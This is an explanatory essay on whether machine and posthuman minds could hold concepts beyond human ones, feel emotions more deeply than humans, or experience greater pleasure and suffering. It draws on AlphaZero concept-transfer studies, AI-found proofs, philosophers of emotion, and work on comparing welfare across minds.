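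Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess model, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early stages of processing with up to 85% accuracy, but in later stages the accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. They call this a drift toward "alien representations". However, the drop in accuracy doesn't establish that the model uses non-human concepts. The later stages are closer to choosing a move, so they may no longer need a record of who controls the centre.

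In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words that both can use. They tested two such words, one to control the length of a model's answers and one to make the answers more varied. The method worked, but humans already understand length and variety, so it is still unknown whether a new word could teach people a concept that only a machine has.

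### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people a machine's concepts without using words. They also write M for what machines know and H for what humans know, but their M − H contains everything machines know that humans don't know yet, including things humans might easily learn.

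AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for sets of weights that gave a higher score to the continuation it preferred than to those it rejected. If v is the list of weights, z⁺ the activations at some point in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activations at the same point in a rejected one, they required that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. With v = (2, 0, 1), for example, activations of (3, 5, 1) score 7 and activations of (1, 9, 2) score 4. For concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoided, the researchers reversed the inequality. They favoured solutions with mostly zero weights, so that each solution would represent a single idea.

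Many of the candidate concepts were already known to chess players or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it examples, which eliminated 97.6%. They then dropped 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not consistently account for them better than human games did, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

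Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, with no label or explanation of the concept, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
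|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further forward, let a pawn attack it, and then retreated it to the same square. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

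Another puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move, followed later by a pawn advance that exposes White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The concept is a little like pattern 417 in that they can locate it and give examples but can't fully say what it is. Even so, the grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to two of four. People may be able to start learning a machine's concept from examples before anybody can define it, as children do with most words.

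Schut and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept. The average gain was statistically significant, but there were only four players, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. When the researchers taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they checked for general improvement by comparing the results with those from training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison for the humans. And since they selected concepts that a machine could learn from examples, the results don't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

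Finding a concept inside a machine is also not evidence that the machine has experiences. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", but nothing in the study suggests that AlphaZero enjoyed them. Pierucci and colleagues likewise distinguish their argument, which is about representation, from Nagel's argument about bats' experience.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

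In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a kind of logic puzzle with n statements that may be true or false and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about a billion for 30 statements.

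According to the hypothesis, every method of solving these puzzles takes time that grows at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed number c greater than zero. In OpenAI's method, the exponent grows roughly like n × log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below cn however small c is. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

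People began to simplify the machine's proof almost at once. OpenAI announced it on 26 October, and by 28 October Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler version, aiming for clarity instead of the fastest possible method. Fortnow advised readers who wanted to understand the proof to start with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof a month later, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. They say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and explore possible approaches.

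Checking a proof is different from understanding it. OpenAI's proof and Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) both have versions in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Anthropic's model found the core 3-SAT algorithm with no human input, and the paper's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

The same gap exists for human proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his adviser, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. After many hours, Fortnow felt he had checked every step, but when Sipser asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

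Someone who understands a proof can use it to answer questions that its author didn't address. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider worked out how large a puzzle has to be before OpenAI's fastest method does more than try every combination. It must have at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ statements and conditions, so the method doesn't help with any puzzle that would fit in a computer. OpenAI's paper doesn't give this figure. Szeider also confirmed that the statement OpenAI verified in Lean correctly expresses the intended result. Lean can't confirm this, because it checks only that a proof establishes a given statement.

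An earlier result shows that people can also appreciate a machine's ideas. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The main trick was to keep the scale fixed while moving to richer and richer number systems. The mathematician Will Sawin wrote that it hadn't been obvious to any human why this would work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. But experts could follow the method once they saw it, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes them calling it "clever" and "elegant."

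These cases support Deutsch's view that humans can understand whatever can be explained, but they are easy cases for it, because the models learned mathematics from humans and a written proof has to consist of steps that others can check. The activations that led a model to the proof don't have to make sense to anyone. A reader of O'Donnell's version may understand why the hypothesis is false without knowing how the model found the proof.

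Human understanding also takes time. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen discusses an AI proof that improves on a 2016 theorem of his. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly exists, but expects to need some time to digest it, even though it starts where his own paper left off. After the 3-SAT news, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) joked that people were still struggling to digest "the previous courses" of an endless buffet. If machines keep producing results faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians will have more and more theorems they can trust but don't understand, even if they could understand any one of them given enough time.

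## What would make an emotion deeper than a human one?

Grandmasters could tell that AlphaZero's ideas were good because the ideas won games. There is no such test for emotions, so it is harder to say how a future mind's feelings could surpass ours. They might be stronger, but a strong emotion isn't always a deep one. Suppose a bus misses a man by inches. His heart pounds and his hands shake, but half an hour later he is eating lunch and thinking about football. His sister lost her husband two years ago. On most days she feels at most an ache, which is less intense than her brother's fright, but her grief is much deeper. Because of her husband's death, she has moved house, made peace with her mother and changed her mind about what she wants from the rest of her life.

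### Scheler's layers and Pugmire's tests

The German philosopher Max Scheler (1874–1928) noticed that people can have opposite feelings at the same time. An unhappy person can enjoy a glass of good wine, and a happy person can have toothache. If all feelings lay on a single scale from bad to good, the wine and the unhappiness ought to blend into one middling mood, but they don't. Scheler concluded that feelings lie at different depths. Sánchez-Migallón and Giménez-Amaya (2014), in *Phenomenological analysis of the emotional life*, describe his four layers:

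| Layer | What the feeling belongs to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | One part of the body | Physical pain, physical pleasure |
| Vital | The living body as a whole | Tiredness, vigour, fear, shame |
| Psychic | The self, without involving the body | Sadness, enjoyment, melancholy |
| Spiritual | The whole person | Despair, serenity, peace of mind |

Scheler thought that deeper feelings give meaning to shallower ones, but not the reverse. A serene person and a bitter one can have the same toothache and suffer it differently. Chronic pain looks like a counterexample, since months of it can drive someone to despair. Scheler could reply that the pain causes the despair, but that the person despairs over the life they have lost rather than over the pain itself. He also thought that people have less control over their deeper feelings. They can't give themselves peace of mind at will, the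 way they can give themselves a pleasant taste by eating a biscuit.

Scheler similarly ranked values from superficial to deep: pleasure, utility, vitality, culture and holiness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Scheler* (2011). He believed people can feel this order in how long and how fully each value satisfies them. Many readers who accept the layers of feeling will doubt that holiness is the deepest value.

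The layers separate kinds of feeling, so they don't help much in comparing feelings of the same kind. Sadness about a cancelled picnic is in the same layer as sadness about a death. There is also no obvious place in the layers for posthuman feelings. A mind without a body might lack the first two layers, and it is hard to see what feelings in a fifth could belong to, since those in the fourth already belong to the whole person. Perhaps members of a group mind, like the one in Stapledon's novel, would have feelings that belonged to the group.

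David Pugmire's book *Sound Sentiments* (2005) is more useful for comparing two emotions of the same kind. Pugmire remarks that if it started to rain while a man was polishing his car, we could say "He felt it deeply!" only as a joke. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists his five tests of depth as belief, feeling, embeddedness, import and truth.

The belief test excludes emotions about things that a person merely imagines. The feeling test excludes someone who knows that a friend has died and feels almost nothing. An emotion is embedded if much else in the person's life depends on what it concerns. When Julius Caesar sees Brutus among his assassins, he loses more than a friend, because if he can't trust Brutus, he can't trust anybody. Import means that the object of the emotion has to matter, so a petty man's resentment isn't profound even if he organises his whole life around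 small insults.

An emotion can also be deep because it overturns what someone believes. Oedipus discovers that he has killed his father and married his mother, and his picture of himself collapses. *Sound Sentiments*, Milligan's review of the book, explains why Pugmire still counts this as a case of embeddedness. The discovery destroys Oedipus only because his other convictions, about incest and killing a parent, stay in place.

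The truth test is the most doubtful. Pugmire considers Othello's jealousy shallow, despite its intensity, because it has no basis in fact. But suppose a mother hears that her son has drowned at sea and mourns him for a year, until he comes home. Her belief was false, yet her grief was surely as deep as any other parent's. Pugmire himself wants to allow that a medieval Christian's fear of hell could be profound whether or not hell exists. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that he needs a test of justification instead of truth, which seems right, since the mother had good reason for her belief and Othello had little evidence beyond a handkerchief and Iago's word.

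Milligan worries that Pugmire loosens the test too far by accepting beliefs that a whole society shares. Creon, the rule-bound official who later becomes king of Thebes, would then pass all the tests, although he seems much shallower than Oedipus.

### Could a more capable mind feel more deeply?

These accounts suggest at least four ways one emotion can be deeper than another. Its object can be more central to what the person cares about. The person can understand that object better. The emotion can involve more of the mind, including memory, imagination and reasoning, and it can shape the person's conduct for longer.

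An emotion can be deep in one of these ways and shallow in another. Parents may love a newborn more than anything else while knowing almost nothing about it. A biographer may understand her subject far better but care far less. It may be impossible to say which attachment is deeper overall. A posthuman emotion would clearly be deeper than a human one only if it matched the human one in all four ways and exceeded it in at least one.

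A future mind's concerns could not be much more central to it than some of ours are to us. Some parents would die for their children, and it is hard to care about something more than that. Milligan quotes Pugmire's view that the gravity of an event depends on "how great a range of one's concerns it touches", which could mean either the number of concerns or the share of them. Suppose a human has ten serious concerns and a death affects nine, while a posthuman has a thousand and a similar death affects 300. The death affects more of the posthuman's concerns but a smaller share of them, 30% rather than 90%. If the share matters more, a mind with very wide interests might find it harder to feel anything as deeply as we do.

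Understanding leaves much more room for emotions deeper than human ones. When a language dies out, most people who read about it are briefly sorry. A linguist who spent years with its last speakers grieves more deeply because she knows what has been lost. Humans also have trouble taking in large numbers. In a study published in 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 for saving 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

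Nobody can mourn 200,000 earthquake victims one by one, or even remember their names. A mind that could learn about each victim, and give each death the attention we give a neighbour's, would feel a deeper sorrow than any human can. This may be the best example of a deeper emotion, because people recognise that their own response falls short. They can understand why the sorrow would be deeper without being able to imagine how it would feel.

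A larger mind could also devote more attention to an emotion. Human attention is limited, so a grieving person who has to concentrate on driving will hardly think of the dead for a minute or two. A posthuman might be able to drive, talk and grieve at once. But the same ability could make the grief shallower if only one part of the mind grieved while the rest did other things.

Greater capacity doesn't determine how long an emotion lasts either. Someone who lived for a thousand years could mourn for centuries, but would also have time to recover. Duration is a weak sign of depth, since people can keep up a petty feud for fifty years.

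A widow who had spent four waking hours a day with her husband for forty years, and who remembered every moment, would have about 58,000 hours of memories. A human widow keeps a tiny part of this, and her memories change each time she recalls them. After his wife's death, C. S. Lewis wrote in *A Grief Observed* (1961) that he feared his own impressions of her were slowly covering the real woman, like falling snow.

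The posthuman widow remembers her husband perfectly, so she grieves for the man as he was, including the dull evenings and the quarrels in which he was right. Her grief rests on a better understanding of him than any human's could, and it probably engages more of her mind, because almost anything can remind her of something he said. But it need not be more central to her life, since perfect memory doesn't make her love him more.

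We can't easily predict how this would affect her conduct. If she can relive any evening as vividly as when it happened, he may seem less absent and she may find it easier to go on, or she may never stop going back. In 2006 Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a woman, later identified as Jill Price, who could recall what she had done on almost any day since her early teens. She told them most people called her memory a gift, but she called it a burden. Bostrom concedes that it isn't obvious how much forgetting is desirable. The widow's grief would be deeper than ours in at least one way, but that doesn't mean anyone should want it.

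### Emotions that nobody has had

Perfect memory would deepen an emotion we already know, and Bostrom thinks posthumans might also have entirely new ones. He writes more about emotional enhancement than about depth, and admits that emotional enhancement is considerably harder to define than cognitive enhancement. Most people would agree that curing someone's suicidal depression improves their capacity for emotion, but whether a change improves a healthy person's capacity depends heavily on what one values.

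Bostrom begins with emotional changes that people already try to make, such as feeling less contempt, staying calm, being more responsive to those who deserve their trust and getting over irrational fears. He considers any change that makes an emotional character more excellent to be an enhancement, and accepts that very different characters could be excellent. A posthuman emotional capacity would be far more excellent than any human's.

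Excellence and depth are different, though. Losing a fear of spiders improves a person without making their emotions any deeper. Medea hates the husband who left her so deeply that she kills their children, but her hatred is not excellent. So posthuman characters could be better than ours without having deeper emotions, or the reverse.

A new emotion could be as shallow as annoyance at the rain. But Bostrom conjectures that our brains can't produce some emotions we would recognise as extremely valuable if we came to have them, as children recognise the value of romantic love when they are older. Whether there could be such emotions depends partly on what an emotion is.

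Two copies of the same brain emulation might live apart for ten years and then meet. They would share every memory from before the copying and none from after it. Their feelings for each other might not quite match love for a sibling, self-regard or nostalgia. Psychologists and philosophers would disagree about whether this was a new emotion.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that all mammals share seven basic emotional systems in old regions deep in the brain: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic (or grief) and play. Electrical stimulation of these regions makes animals behave as if they were afraid or enraged. Panksepp also found that tiny doses of opioids make chicks separated from their companions cry less, and he thought that human grief grew out of the same system. On his theory, the two copies would probably feel familiar emotions about an unfamiliar object. A wholly new basic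 emotion would need a new brain system, so the theory fits well with the idea that there are some emotions a human brain can't have. It also implies that much of what makes human grief deeper than a chick's distress comes from thought and memory, and a posthuman could have much more of both without any new system.

The list of seven may be short partly because neuroscientists, as Sánchez-Migallón and Giménez-Amaya point out, mostly study emotions they can observe in all mammals and pay little attention to the variety people report.

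The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that brains construct emotions by using concepts to make sense of sensations from the body. She describes a date on which she mistook a flushed face and fluttering stomach for attraction, when she actually had flu. On her theory, the copies could have a new emotion as soon as they had a concept for what they felt, and humans often acquire emotions in this way. New emotions would then be easy to acquire but less alien, since a human who learned the concept might be able to have the emotion too. However, a human might be unable to learn some posthuman concepts, and a being with a very different body would have different sensations to interpret.

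The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that emotions are judgements about the value of things that matter to our lives and that we don't fully control. *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), her book on this theory, starts from her grief at her mother's death, according to a profile by the NEH, the US humanities agency. On this view, to grieve is to judge that someone important to one's own life has gone for good. The copies' emotion might be the judgement that "this person, whose childhood was mine, matters to me and is no longer me". A human can understand that sentence without being able to make the judgement sincerely.

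A common objection to Nussbaum is that people can have an emotion while judging that it is mistaken. Kurth, in *Emotion*, describes the Skywalk, a glass platform built to withstand a magnitude 8 earthquake and the weight of 71 loaded jumbo jets. Some visitors are terrified on it even though they know it is safe. Nussbaum could say they hold two conflicting judgements, but this sounds a little strained. The objection matters less for deep emotions than for emotions in general, because an emotion that conflicts with everything a person knows is rarely deep. The visitors' fear, for example, would fail Pugmire's belief test.

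All three theories allow for new emotions, but only Panksepp's gives a clear reason to think a new emotion would require a different brain. On the other two theories, the copies' emotion is distinctive mainly because of their situation and how they think about it, and humans can understand much of both.

### The case for staying fragile

Nussbaum also gives the best argument that posthumans would feel less deeply than we do. In "Transcending Humanity", an essay in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she discusses Odysseus, who turns down the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality. As *Odysseus, Calypso, and the Philosophy of Immortality* points out, Calypso is more beautiful than his wife Penelope, and her island is more idyllic than rocky Ithaca. Odysseus still wants to go home to a woman who will grow old and die, and most readers want him to go. Nussbaum thinks this is because a god's life would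 have no place for much of what we love and admire in a human one.

Nussbaum's argument follows from her theory of emotion. If grief is the judgement that something important and beyond one's control has gone, a being that could lose nothing would have nothing to grieve over. It would also have nothing to fear and no occasion to be brave. If love involves needing someone and knowing that one could lose them, such a being would not love as we do. The Stoics accepted much of this reasoning and concluded that wise people should free themselves from such emotions, whereas Nussbaum accepts it but thinks we should remain vulnerable to loss. In an interview quoted by The Marginalian (2026), she says that a good life means "being more like a plant than like a jewel".

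Nussbaum gives more examples in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), which Fischer (1999) discusses in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*. Parents feed and protect children who would otherwise die. Justice and generosity are largely about sharing things that people need to live. Without these needs, relationships would become "optional" and "playful", like those of Homer's gods, who quarrel and make love with little at stake. Nussbaum also thinks people put so much effort into what they do because they know they can't do it for ever.

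Compassion may need vulnerability too. In an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Nussbaum discusses a Greek tragedy about the defeated Trojans. The Greeks in the audience could pity their old enemies because they saw their own vulnerability in them. Bostrom imagines a posthuman who is always ready to feel with those who suffer misfortunes. Nussbaum could ask how well posthumans would feel with others' misfortunes if they couldn't suffer any themselves.

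She favours a kind of self-improvement that Lele (2012), in *Of transcendence*, calls "transcendence by descent". It means going further into human life, for example by loving people more perceptively, instead of trying to leave it behind. The early steps in Bostrom's story of becoming posthuman, in which a person grows warmer towards those they love, would fit this description quite well.

Fischer replies that immortals could still have plenty to lose. They could suffer terrible pain, disfigurement, financial ruin and separation from the people they love, and they would need courage to face any of these. Their children could be injured even if they couldn't die, and a failed marriage could hurt for a very long time. Nussbaum's own earlier book, *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), supports him on courage, because it names serious damage as an alternative to death: "There is no courage without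 the risk of death or of serious damage" (quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*).

Few future minds would be immortal. Suppose that people stopped ageing but had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year. They would live for 2,000 years on average, and about 63% of them would die before that age. Someone who died would lose, on average, another 2,000 years of life, and a friend might lose the company of someone they had known for centuries. These people would have more to lose than we do, and their love might involve more fear than ours.

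In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh (2011) argues that technology would transform human vulnerabilities without removing them, because posthumans would still depend on others. A brain emulation, for instance, would need electricity and would be at the mercy of whoever owned the computer, and its lover might leave it. Greater understanding could add new ways to be hurt, since someone who notices more will also notice when a friend starts to lose interest.

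So Nussbaum's argument works against invulnerable minds but not against more capable ones. It is most worrying for minds that gain control over their own feelings. If the widow with the perfect memory could also switch off her grief, she would have lost just as much, but the loss would affect her only if she allowed it. If Scheler was right that people have the least control over their deepest feelings, a mind with complete control over its feelings might lose its deepest ones, or at least change them a great deal.

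A widow's grief would not be shallow just because she could switch it off. Most people could leave their marriages, and those who stay are no less devoted for having that choice. If she could stop grieving and chose not to, she might be showing more love than a widow who had no choice. But if everyone she knew switched off their grief as soon as it became inconvenient, they would soon live much as Homer's gods do.

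## How much stronger than ours could pleasure and suffering be?

A mind that could switch off its grief could presumably also increase its joy. The limit would depend on its hedonic range, the span from the worst feeling it can have to the best, measured by strength rather than depth.

How intensely humans can feel pleasure and pain probably depends a lot on what helped our ancestors survive and have children. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think this explains why our worst pains seem stronger than our best pleasures. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much per second. Intense pain was therefore more useful than equally intense pleasure. Somebody designing a mind from scratch could ignore this history and make its pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture,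 or perhaps make both its pleasures and its pains stronger than any human's.

This is a good reason to think that human pleasure could have been stronger, but it doesn't show how much stronger. Natural selection may have stopped where more pleasure was no longer useful, or where neurons could not produce more. People who inject heroin often describe the first rush as better than anything in ordinary life, so everyday pleasures don't seem to reach the brain's limit. Nobody knows what that limit is, let alone the limit for other kinds of mind.

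### Ways for a digital mind to be happier than we are

Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". They describe nine ways a digital mind could become one, assuming it can have feelings or interests.

One way a digital mind could have more pleasure or suffering than we do is by running faster. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds with humanlike abilities to think at least thousands of times faster than we do. A mind that ran 1,000 times faster would live through a subjective year in under nine hours. They argue that how much happiness it gets depends on its subjective time. This seems right, since by the end of a working day it would have a year's worth of conversations and jokes to remember.

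Another is hedonic skew, or how much time a mind spends in the better feelings it can already have. Hunger limits how much we enjoy food, boredom spoils repeated pleasures, and not everyone can be the most admired. Engineers could loosen these restrictions. A mind whose every day was as good as the best day of a human life would be extraordinarily happy without feeling anything new. A wider hedonic range, which Shulman and Bostrom consider more speculative, would add levels of bliss that no human brain can produce.

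Other routes depend on different ideas of well-being. If a life goes well when its owner's preferences are satisfied, engineers could build a mind that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars, which is already true. The size of a mind might matter too. If well-being grows faster than the resources needed to build a mind, a few giant minds would produce the most well-being from a given supply of resources, and if it grows more slowly, vast numbers of tiny minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of exactly human size made the most efficient use of resources.

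### Life without pain

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to redesign the nervous system so that even people's lowest moods are pleasant. They would still need to know when something was wrong, but he thinks dips in happiness could warn them as pain does now. He calls this living on "gradients of bliss". If touching a hot stove took someone's mood from 90 to 60, on a scale where 0 is neutral, the drop would be as large as a fall from 10 to −20.

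Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, has a rare mutation that leaves her feeling almost no pain. She scores extremely low on tests for anxiety and depression. Her cheerfulness has not stopped her from working or bringing up children, which is encouraging for Pearce. But she has burnt herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled her flesh burning. Removing pain is dangerous unless something else warns of injury, and nobody has shown that a drop in bliss would make a person pull their hand away quickly enough.

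In *Superhappiness*, an essay from BLTC, which he founded, Pearce tentatively predicts that posthumans will enjoy bliss billions of times richer than ours. He considers the objection that "a thousand times happier", unlike "a thousand times taller", may not make sense, but replies that neuroscientists could find the brain mechanisms behind happiness and amplify them. In experiments, gene therapy has already given the nerves that carry pain from arthritic joints a thousand times as many opioid receptors, and the pain went away. But amplifying a mechanism a thousandfold doesn't make the feeling a thousand times stronger, just as ten violins sound only about twice as loud as one.

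Bostrom suspects that humans could not sustain much more pleasure without becoming manic or losing touch with the world. Pearce also worries about mania. Bostrom thinks other kinds of mind might cope better, and an experience that would consume us might be merely "spicy" to a posthuman.

This raises a problem about what "strong" means. We call a pleasure intense partly because it is hard to think about anything else while it lasts. If a posthuman can do unrelated work during an experience that would overwhelm a human, one could say that it feels the same bliss and has attention to spare, or that it feels less. Shulman and Bostrom suggest in a footnote that even if the strongest possible feeling is one that takes over a whole mind, a larger mind might contain more of it. That is plausible, but then the amount of feeling is different from how fully it takes over the mind, and it is unclear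 how anyone would measure it.

### Suffering beyond anything in biology

Any method that lets engineers extend the range of pleasure could also let them extend the range of pain. Human suffering has some limits because people faint or die, but a program need not do either.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical brain emulation called Emma, which a company builds from scans of thousands of people. To make sure she stays safe and useful, the company puts her through betrayals and bereavements in virtual worlds, adjusts her mind when she reacts badly, and erases her memories. One stage of this training lasts about ten million subjective years, although less than two years pass outside.

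Most of the harms Emma suffers are familiar, but Bradley and Saad also warn of "alien harms", which humans could neither undergo nor imagine undergoing. Emma's brain is modelled on human brains, but her training could change her so much that we could no longer imagine her experiences. If bats can have sensations unlike any of ours, other minds may be able to suffer in ways that we can't. In earlier work, Bradley and Saad argued that the space of possible minds is so vast that the kinds of suffering we know are unlikely to be among the worst. They considered a short-lived "disutility monster", a digital system whose suffering is so severe that it matters more than all the other suffering in the world.

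The size of the space is no better evidence here than it was for Bostrom's posthuman joys. A harm could be alien but trivial, like an itch in a sense that humans lack. But alien harms would be especially hard to prevent. The company could monitor Emma for states that accompany pain in humans, but Bradley and Saad point out that during much of her training she would be in states far outside the normal human range. If one of those states were agony, the monitoring might miss it.

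### A hundred thousand times as much

Suppose that a digital mind runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, feels everything ten times as strongly and exists in ten copies. If a human and these copies spend the same calendar year in otherwise similar moods, the copies together have

1,000 × 10 × 10 = 100,000

times as much pleasure as the human. The same multiplication works for pain. If a fault hurts the copies for an hour while an engineer is at lunch, each copy suffers for 1,000 subjective hours, or about six weeks. Together they suffer for 10,000 hours, and since the pain is ten times as strong, it adds up to 100,000 hours of the human kind, which is more than eleven years.

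In this example, each copy feels 10,000 times as much as a human, and the total reaches 100,000 only because there are ten copies. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for the research group Arb Research, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate having many happy minds with having one very happy mind when they include rapid copying among the ways to become a super-beneficiary.

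Speed is fairly easy to measure and copies are fairly easy to count, at least for brain emulations. If a person and an exact duplicate were both in agony, most of us would want to help both, though some people doubt that a second copy in exactly the same state adds to the total pleasure or suffering. Minds are harder to count in stranger systems, since a network of processors might be one large mind or a thousand small ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that estimates of such systems' welfare require some sense of how large an individual is.

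The factor of ten for strength is meaningful only if the human's feelings and the machine's can be measured on the same scale. If they can't, the 100,000 is meaningless too. *Futures with Digital Minds* asked experts about minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare, and some questioned whether the figure meant anything.

### The search for a common scale

Doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, where 10 is usually the worst pain imaginable. In a 2021 survey by Mark Burish and colleagues, people with cluster headaches rated their attacks at 9.7 on average, while those who had given birth rated labour at 7.2. If the ratings are in proportion to the pain, the headaches are about 35% worse. *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) argues that such ratings are logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the strength of the feeling instead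 of adding a fixed amount. If each point doubled the pain, the headaches would be nearly six times as bad as labour.

He bases this partly on personal accounts and a pilot study in which people ranked and compared their most extreme experiences. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) develop the idea into the "heavy-tailed valence hypothesis", according to which human pleasures and pains already cover an enormous range. If they are right, a mind that felt ten times as strongly as we do might not be very exotic, because some people's worst hour may be more than ten times as bad as other people's. The ratings alone can't show whether they are right, because a patient who rates a pain at 9.7 hasn't said how much the pain increases with each point.

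Ratings are even harder to compare between individuals. If one dog yelps more than another at the same injection, it may be in more pain or just be noisier. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, calls this a problem of underdetermination, because the same measurements could reflect a difference in what the animals feel or in how they show it. The problem would be especially severe for a machine trained to describe its joy in superlatives, since the training could explain its words however strong or weak the joy was.

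Trade-offs give better evidence about a single mind. If a woman would give up ten minutes of her favourite pleasure for one minute of a new one, and nothing else affects her choice, the new one is worth ten times as much to her, minute for minute. But her choices don't show how strongly she feels compared with anyone else. Economists represent preferences with numbers, such as 0 for staying at home, 1 for dinner and 2 for a concert. Multiplying these by ten gives 0, 10 and 20, which predict the same choices, even when she has to gamble on getting the concert. A mind that felt everything ten times as strongly could therefore behave just like her.

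In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the smallest difference a person can notice as a common unit. Argenziano and Gilboa revive this idea in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018) and argue that people's consumer choices are enough to apply it. If a human could distinguish 50 levels between misery and bliss and a machine could distinguish 500, the machine's range would be ten times as wide by this measure.

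Counting steps gives a definite answer, but it may measure how finely a mind divides its feelings rather than how strong they can get. Marking a thermometer in hundredths of a degree instead of whole degrees doesn't raise the highest temperature it can measure. Similarly, a program that stored its mood as a 32-bit number could have over four billion levels that all fall between mild boredom and mild amusement. Counting steps also conflicts with the logarithmic proposal. If each noticeable step made a feeling 10% stronger, about 24 extra steps would make it ten times as strong, whereas Edgeworth's method would add only 24 units.

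### Is everyone's best equally good?

In an objection to Shulman and Bostrom, the Arb Research post suggests that looking for a common scale may be a mistake. Its author thinks one of the best ways to compare pleasures between minds implies that every mind's maximum is equally intense. If so, a machine could be at its maximum more often or for longer than we are, but it could never feel a pleasure stronger than our greatest.

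In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (1995) argues that if well-being consists only of satisfying preferences, the only correct way to compare people is to score everyone's best outcome as 1 and everyone's worst as 0. Someone whose preferences are all satisfied can't have them satisfied any further, so any two people in that position must be equally well off. On this scale nobody can gain more than 1, so no being could gain a million times as much as a human can.

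This rule has odd results. The mind that wants only fourteen stars already has everything it wants, so it scores 1, above nearly every human. People who can imagine marvellous things count as worse off than those who can't, because the top of their scale is higher. Hausman accepts such consequences, but takes them as evidence that well-being isn't the satisfaction of preferences. A reader of a summary of his article pointed out that a bacterium going from its worst state to its best would gain as much as a human who did the same. This assumes that bacteria have preferences, but the same problem arises for any simple animal that has them.

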